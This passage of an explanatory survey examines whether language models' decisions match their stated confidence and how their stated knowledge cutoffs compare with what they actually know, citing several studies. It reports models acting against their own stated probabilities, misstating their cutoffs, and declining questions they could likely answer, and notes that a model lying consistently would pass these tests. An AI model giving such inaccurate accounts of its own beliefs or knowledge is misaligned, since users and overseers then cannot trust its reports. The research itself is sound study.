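The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so it is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Each case has one z across all 16 prompts, and each prompt has one α and one β across all cases. β is always positive, so a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. A prompt's threshold is the belief z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, where logit(z) = −α ÷ β.

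β determines how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold. Suppose a model has the correct threshold of one-third for the 2-to-1 bet on rain, and its belief is 60%. The odds of rain are then 1.5 to 1, three times the threshold odds of 0.5 to 1. If β is 1, the odds that the model accepts are 3 to 1, so it still declines a quarter of the time. If β is 4, the odds are 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and it almost always accepts. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't hold the belief it stated.

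The researchers treated the stated probability as a number that varies around z, by a little in some models and by more in others, and they modeled the choices among five options with a formula like the one for decisions. They estimated α and β from most of the cases and tested the predictions on the 20% they had held out. For each held-out case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

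They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly ranks two cases to which the model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions for the strongest models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or replacing the formula with a more flexible curve, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

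In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used a single α and β for all the decisions with thresholds, costs or bets, and put the threshold implied by each prompt into the formula. They predicted decisions in a kind of case or a style of prompt that they had left out when setting α and β. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked the decisions almost perfectly. These models apparently applied a stated threshold similarly whether they were screening a patient or voting in a game.

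The stated probability was a fairly good measure of z. In the best models, it alone predicted decisions over 90% as well as all the other answers together, measured by performance above chance. It was less informative in weaker models, whose decisions were also harder to predict from any number. A doctor who uses a strong model could therefore learn a good deal about its likely recommendations by asking it for one probability.

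### A consistent belief with the wrong threshold

A model can score high on concordance and still contradict its stated probabilities, because concordance measures only whether the predictions rank the cases correctly. Suppose a model accepts the 2-to-1 bet whenever it states a probability above 70% and declines it otherwise. Its stated probabilities predict every choice, but for each patient it puts between 33% and 70%, it declines a bet that it should accept at that probability.

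Smolin and Wilder looked for such errors by comparing the threshold in each prompt with the one that fitted the model's decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructions. Those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and changed depending on whether the prompt described a threshold, costs or a bet. Models often needed a stronger belief to answer yes when the decision was a bet, though the researchers say caution about risk could explain this. They conclude that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities.

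Smolin and Wilder defined z to equal the stated probability on average, so it is hard to tell whether the error is in the decision or in the stated probability. A model that regularly overstated its probabilities would seem to require too much confidence before acting, even if it applied the instructions correctly to its real belief. But overstatement would shift the thresholds equally for all three prompt styles, so the differences between styles must come from how the model handles the instructions.

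Some models barely adjust their thresholds. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and no answer scored zero. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, ten models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, but its decisions matched this rule only 19% of the time at penalties of 10 or more. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

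The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding any answer in which the model had stated too little confidence. This raised GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.688 to −0.004, and the other nine models also improved. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty and didn't act on it. But all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The gains show that the models should have declined more often, but they don't show that stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

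A model's stated confidence may mainly reflect how committed the model is to its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026) argues this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, based on a test in which models could abstain.

The two studies also asked for different kinds of decision. Wang and colleagues asked models to hold back their own answers, and suspect that models have a strong general tendency to answer. Smolin and Wilder always had the model choose between two actions, so a model with this tendency could still follow the threshold.

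### Decisions that add to the stated probability

If a model's stated probability of illness reflects all the information it has about a patient's risk, its decision shouldn't give a doctor any more information about whether the patient is ill. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used this idea to build a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the patient, rule out the condition or decline to decide. They used four medical tasks with 200 patients each, and ran GPT-5 with both minimal and extensive reasoning.

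In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decision contained information about the true diagnosis that its stated probability lacked. Adding the decision to the information used to predict the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by 15.2% on average for Llama, and by 4.9% for GPT-5 with extensive reasoning.

Yamin and colleagues say that a rational agent whose decisions show this pattern must know more than it says. But the pattern could also come from random variation in the stated number. A probability and a decision from separate conversations are two imperfect readings of the same belief, like readings from two imprecise thermometers. Together they will usually predict the diagnosis better than the probability alone, even if the model isn't withholding anything.

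Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they inferred the belief from all 16 answers, each decision added little information about the outcome. For highly capable models, this added information was below 5% of the rate at which the outcome occurred. The two studies used different models, though, so the improvement may not come only from using more answers.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a higher stated probability moved the model towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. In nine of the 16 combinations it clearly did, and in six the result was compatible with such a shift but inconclusive. Llama failed the test on the task about children with a fever.

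### The belief-action gap in agents

Okcu and colleagues also compared beliefs with actions, in the maze experiment where the average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. They call this loss the belief-action gap. They didn't ask the model for a probability. Their decoder supplied one for each place the model might take itself to be, and for whether it had the key and whether the door was open. These probabilities determine the expected values in the formula:

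belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Suppose the decoder gives a 75% chance that the agent is in a cell where moving right is worth 2 and moving up is worth 0, and a 25% chance that it is in a cell where these values are reversed. Moving right is worth 1.5 on average and moving up 0.5, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 1.

A gap of 0.268 is an amount of value, on a scale that the researchers inferred from the model's own choices. It doesn't mean that 27% of the moves were inconsistent, and it isn't comparable to a concordance of 0.9 or to bets that match a forecast 79% of the time. The researchers inferred the values separately for moves before and after reasoning, so even 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale.

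The gap can also shrink because the decoded belief becomes vaguer. If the decoder gave each of the two cells a 50% chance, both moves would be worth 1 on average, and the gap would be zero whichever move the agent chose. The decoded beliefs did become vaguer after reasoning, so this may account for part of the fall. Okcu and colleagues also measured the value lost because the agent didn't know its true situation. That loss rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so it and the gap together fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

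Their tests of the written reasoning give clearer evidence about what determines a move. The researchers combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another and made the model choose immediately. The model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the maze 0.13 to 0.17. It therefore usually followed the written reasoning even when that reasoning didn't fit the maze.

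The model also often changed its preferred move without changing its account of the maze. Okcu and colleagues asked it about its surroundings at various points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed in 682 cases, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of them. Most of the changes in move therefore did not come from correcting what it could report about the maze.

### Whether one number amounts to a belief

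A kidney-risk calculator produces a score from a patient's age, blood pressure and medical history. If 16 rules used this score, such as "recommend screening if the score is above 20%", that one number would perfectly predict all 16 outputs. Few people would say that the calculator believes anything about the patient, although an interpretationist might. If one number predicts all of a system's outputs, the system scores the same case consistently, which a believer should do but a formula can do too.

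Smolin and Wilder have some evidence that the strongest models do more than this. These models applied stated thresholds in much the same way in medicine, games and science, whereas a calculator works only in the domain it was built for. A model's answers also varied with its reasoning about a case, whereas a score that depended only on the patient's details would stay the same. However, each copy of the model read that reasoning as part of its input, so the copies may simply have been scoring the same, longer text.

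It is also unclear whether the number represents the risk of kidney disease. A model might instead respond to how ill a patient seems in general, which usually goes along with that risk. Its stated probabilities, bets and screening decisions would all follow that impression, and one number would still predict them. To distinguish general illness from kidney risk, a researcher could describe a patient who is seriously ill with something else but has recently had normal kidney tests. If the model's stated probability rose and its decisions changed to match, they would be consistent with each other but wrong about the patient's kidneys.

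These tests also cannot detect a model that lies consistently. A model that deliberately misstated its probability as 10% and made every decision to match would pass. Yamin and colleagues proved that a model that passes their two tests behaves as some roughly rational agent with the stated belief would. They describe this as closer to failing to disprove the stated belief than to proving it.

The tests also barely check whether a model uses the facts it states, because the prompts name the disease and supply most of the information, so the model doesn't have to recall the patient's details or notice that kidney disease matters. A harder test would ask the model to choose a dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body, without mentioning kidney disease. A model that states a 60% chance of the disease should lower the dose or ask for a kidney test first. If it recommends the usual dose,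 even though its answers to the other 16 prompts all agree, it may have failed to connect the drug with the kidneys, as models failed to connect the car wash with the car.

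## Stated knowledge cutoff and the recency of the knowledge used

When asked how recent its information is, a model may reply that its training data ends in June 2024. Its other answers often don't fit that date, although a user could take it to mean that the model knows about events up to that month and nothing later.

A model's reported cutoff is the knowledge cutoff that the model or its developer states. Its effective cutoff is the date to which its knowledge extends, judging by its answers. Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data* (2024) because the two dates can differ and the effective cutoff can vary by subject. They imagine someone who takes tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

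### Where the stated date comes from

When a model states its knowledge cutoff, it may be repeating a date its developer put in the prompt. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Meta's open model Muse Glimmer comes with a template that adds the model's cutoff and today's date to the conversation. The model can also learn the date in fine-tuning, like any other fact, if the developer's examples include a question about the cutoff with a fixed reply.

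A model may also get its stated cutoff from older text about other models. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the training data of models trained on web pages from the following years probably includes many chatbot replies that mention that date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked 35 models for their cutoffs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, both answered September 2021, and so did OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer. The paper doesn't test where these answers came from, and suggests that overly cautious fine-tuning could also explain the gpt-oss-120b reply.

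None of these sources involves checking what the model has stored. Much of the pre-training text has no date, so the weights need not record when the data ended. A model could estimate its cutoff by recalling the latest events it knows about, but the estimate would usually be too early. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains less text about the last months before the cutoff than about earlier months.

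*LLMLagBench* reports results for 35 models, and developers had declared a cutoff for 23 of them. Of these 23, 17 stated an earlier cutoff than their developer did, six stated the same one, and none stated a later one. Four of the six matching models were Meta's Llama models, which may have been repeating a date that Meta supplied.

### Comparing versions of the same page

Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs without asking models any questions. They took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected the version of each page from every month between April 2016 and April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicted the beginning of each version, using a quantity called perplexity:

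perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(actual next token))

A model has a perplexity of 2 if it gives every correct next token a probability of one-half, and 10 if it gives each one a probability of one-tenth. The researchers averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 5%, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three early open models, including Pythia, had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020. Their training data, a public collection called the Pile, contains a Wikipedia copy from that month, included three times. The RedPajama models had the lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

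The RedPajama training data is public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use heavily in pre-training. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 can contain 2016 versions of Wikipedia pages, so adding a recent collection also adds a lot of old text.

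Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, but their filters miss many near-copies. In one training set, two copies of a document that differed only in spacing both survived. Another set, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies of Wikipedia pages from other sites. Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. Deduplicating the Pile removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and the version of Pythia trained on the deduplicated set had an earlier effective cutoff.

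The models in this study are long obsolete, and most developers of current models don't publish the data needed to repeat the search. The measure shows which version's wording a model predicts best, not the latest fact it has learned. A RedPajama model could have learned about a 2022 event and still predict the 2019 version of a page best. But the measure suggests which version the model is likely to use when a question gives no date.

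### Testing knowledge of dated events

Pęzik and colleagues measured effective cutoffs by asking models about news events, which also works for models available only through a company's servers. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then chose 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They rejected questions that a model could answer without having been trained on the news, such as when Rosh Hashanah began in 2022.

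Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it agreed with the correct one, and its scores matched those of two human annotators well. The PELT algorithm then split the scores, ordered by event date, into stretches with different averages. It penalizes each extra split so that it doesn't treat every short run of wrong answers as a change. A sharp fall in the average marks a likely cutoff.

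| Model | Cutoff the developer declared | Cutoff the model stated | Months in which scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April and August 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
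| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

xAI's Grok 4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 on events up to November 2024, about a year after its stated cutoff. The gpt-oss-120b model stated a cutoff of September 2021, but it averaged 0.72 on events up to September 2023 and 0.19 on later ones. It declined only 32% of the questions about those later events, which happened two years or more after its stated cutoff.

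The estimates are harder to interpret for models that often decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about events after a declared date, its scores will fall at that date even if it learned about later events. Such training would resemble the learned refusals that made models deny facts they could use. Pęzik and colleagues report how often each model declined, but they didn't make the models guess.

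They also suggest that a model with two drops, such as Claude Sonnet 4, may have gone through separate phases of training. But at least 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, had a drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have used the same public web data, so the last drop is better evidence of a model's cutoff than the first.

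### Two dates from the developer

Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for software developers, has listed two dates for each model. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the training data cutoff is the end of the broader date range of the data used to train it. Anthropic said it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025, but that the model was most reliable up to January 2025.

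| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the *LLMLagBench* estimate of December 2024 is closer to the reliable date than to the end of the training data. This provides some independent support for giving two dates, though it concerns only one model.

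Anthropic hasn't always distinguished the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable from the date up to which it was trained. Its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the training date for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The developer page lists that as the reliable date for Sonnet but the training date for Opus. In 2025, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to March 2025, which the developer page lists as its training date. A newer version of the developer page refers readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub for both dates. A model that learned its cutoff from text like this could give either date and be repeating something Anthropic had published.

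### Knowing a reform and answering from the old map

A model that has learned about a change may still not use the new facts. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Official tables record what became of each old unit, so researchers can tell exactly which answers should change. Phan and Nguyen used the reform to test 67 models in Vietnamese.

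Phan and Nguyen asked models questions such as which province Hòa Hiệp commune (Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu) is in. The answer used to be Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu and is now Ho Chi Minh City. They asked such questions without any cue, with "As of" and a recent month in front, and with "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units" in front. They counted a model as knowing about the reorganisation if it gave only the new province for at least half of the questions that named the reorganisation.

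At least 20 models passed the test. Without a cue, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the questions. Muse Glimmer, whose template supplies today's date, did best at 55%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 51%. Naming the reorganisation raised eight models to 100%, and giving only the date raised six to 100%. The date cue is better evidence that the models knew the new map, because it doesn't mention a merger. Three models that had failed the test rose from 0% to between 19% and 43% when the question named the reorganisation, probably by guessing a neighbouring province. With the date, they reached at most 8%.

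The plain question may be partly responsible for the old answer, since it names a district and a province that no longer exist. Phan and Nguyen therefore left out the province, but 19 of the 20 models still gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. They also asked about wards by their current names, without a district. For names that had existed before the reform, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave only the old province 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly gave the new province first, so these two seem to have given the old province earlier because the question used an old address.

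Counting only answers that give the new province alone also makes some models look worse than they are. Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone for just 2% of the plain questions, but 70% of its answers gave the old province and then mentioned the change. Only 14% gave the old province with no sign of the change. Across the 14 models that gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the plain questions, the share of answers that gave the old province with no sign of the change ranged from 14% to 100%.

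The researchers suggest that the old map dominates because much more text describes it, and they cite evidence from *Dated Data* that effective cutoffs lag behind reported ones, but they didn't examine any training data. Their results fit other cases in which a model has stored a fact but recalls it only with the right cue. A tester who asked only plain questions would wrongly conclude that most of the 20 models had never learned about the reform.

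### Where the date appears in the prompt

A model could avoid the old answers if it had today's date and accounted for the possibility that its information about provinces might be out of date. Phan and Nguyen varied where they put the date and counted how often the models gave only the old province on 80 questions that did not name the province. The table shows the results for models with knowledge of the reform.

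| How the model got the date | Answers with only the old province, without reasoning | Answers with only the old province, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is" and the date, in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi K3; 29–49% for GPT-6 Luna and Muse Glimmer |
| "As of" and the month, in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse Glimmer |
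| An earlier message or the result of a date tool | 69–99% for six models | 29% for GPT-6 Luna, when told to use the tool |

The position of the date made a large difference. An "as of" date in the question specifies the period, so the model only has to recall the map for that period. Today's date in the system prompt helps only if the model works out that the borders may have changed since most of its training text was written. The car wash question similarly depends on the model noticing that the car has to be there too.

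GPT-5.5's answers did not reflect the date it stated. It gave today's date correctly in all seven checks, probably because the service the researchers used adds it to the prompt, but on the plain questions it always gave only the old province. When the researchers offered a tool for looking up the date without telling the models to use it, five of six models never did. The sixth, GPT-6 Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

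The same Muse Glimmer weights can produce either the old or the new provinces, depending on the dates in the model's template. Without the lines that state its cutoff and today's date, the share of questions for which it gave only the new province fell from 55% to 9%. When those lines contained a date before the reform, it gave only the old province 99% of the time.

The evidence covers one reform in one language and comes from single runs, whose results sometimes changed by up to 10 points when repeated. Phan and Nguyen also designed the date experiments after seeing the first results. A recent date in the question can make a model apply the reform to provinces that did not change. Given such a date, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some wards from these provinces in neighbouring ones, which lowered their accuracy on those wards by 18 to 28 points.

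### Pretending to have an earlier cutoff

Researchers who test forecasting often want a model to ignore what it has learned about recent years. If they ask it to predict share prices for 2015, its training data may include the actual prices, so a good prediction may only reflect memorization. The easiest remedy is to tell the model that its knowledge ends in 2014.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. They used three kinds of question:

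| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that changed | Who is the US president, if the cutoff is in 2022? | 82.5% |
| A word that gained a new meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, if the cutoff is around 2010? | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics, if the cutoff is 2018? | 19.2% |

The 2020 Olympics took place in 2021 because of the Covid pandemic, but a model answering as if it knew nothing after 2018 should expect them in 2020. To do so, it has to ignore the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Models tested this way could usually withhold a later fact when asked for it directly, but in about four out of five cases they still relied on later facts when answering about something else. Similarly, models sometimes still use unlearned facts when answering other questions.

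The 19.2% may be somewhat too low, because a model succeeded on these questions only if it changed its answer after the instruction. A model that already answered 2020 without the instruction had nothing to change. The researchers kept each question if at least one of three models answered it as expected, so other models may have got some of them wrong from the start. Reasoning models did much better on the same questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, depending on the wording of the instruction.

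Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o gave the answer that fitted the earlier cutoff 50.5% of the time. This rose to 64.6% when the researchers had it first write a short sentence restating the cutoff, but fell to 25.1% when they told it to think step by step. They suspect that open-ended reasoning leads a model to write down relevant later events, which then influence its answer. Models trained to reason may handle this better, which would fit the results for DeepSeek-R1 and o3.

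Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The correct answer to every scored question was no, and the model gave it 72% of the time on average with the basic instruction. Restating the cutoff and then recalling relevant facts from before it raised this to 89.5%. But a model that said no to everything would have scored 100%, so the test would need events from before the cutoff to show that the model had kept its earlier knowledge.

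Phan and Nguyen tried something similar by telling 16 models that today was 1 January 2025. All of them then gave only the old province for at least 80% of the questions. This shows little for 12 of the models, because they had done so at least 89% of the time without a date. The clearest change was in Claude Opus 5.5, which had given only the old province 6% of the time without a date.

### When an early date is a mistake

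A model may have good reason to state a cutoff earlier than the end of its training data, because it may know the main events of the last months but not the details. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes models' knowledge as thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche", which includes those last months. For example, when asked about the Vietnamese reform, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Glimmer could name the new province for 68–84% of the wards in provinces that had disappeared, but the new ward for at most 4% of those that had been renamed.

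Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff of April 2024 could be caution of this kind. Its scores had already fallen in early 2023, and it declined nearly half of the questions about events between then and December 2024. But the date may also have come from fine-tuning or from text about another model, and *LLMLagBench* can't distinguish these explanations. gpt-oss-120b's stated cutoff of September 2021 is much harder to defend, because the model's scores stayed level for two more years. It also didn't become cautious after the stated date, since it declined only about 6% of the questions about events before September 2023. Grok 4 also seems to have misstated its cutoff, given how well it answered questions about the following year.

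Caution about recent months is useful only if it also affects the model's answers. A model may tell a user that its knowledge could be out of date, then give an address in a province that no longer exists without mentioning that the province may have changed. Claude Fable 5.1 tends to give the old province and then note the change, which is more useful to someone posting a parcel, even if its stated cutoff is wrong.

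To find out which explanation fits, a researcher can ask a model for its cutoff and then, in fresh conversations, ask about events before and after that date. The researcher should first let the model say that it doesn't know, and then require an answer. If its forced answers about later months are mostly right, the stated date is too early, and any refusals come from training rather than ignorance. If they are mostly wrong, the date is a reasonable guide to when the model's knowledge becomes unreliable. If they are right about major events but wrong about details, the model needs two dates, as Anthropic gives for its own models.
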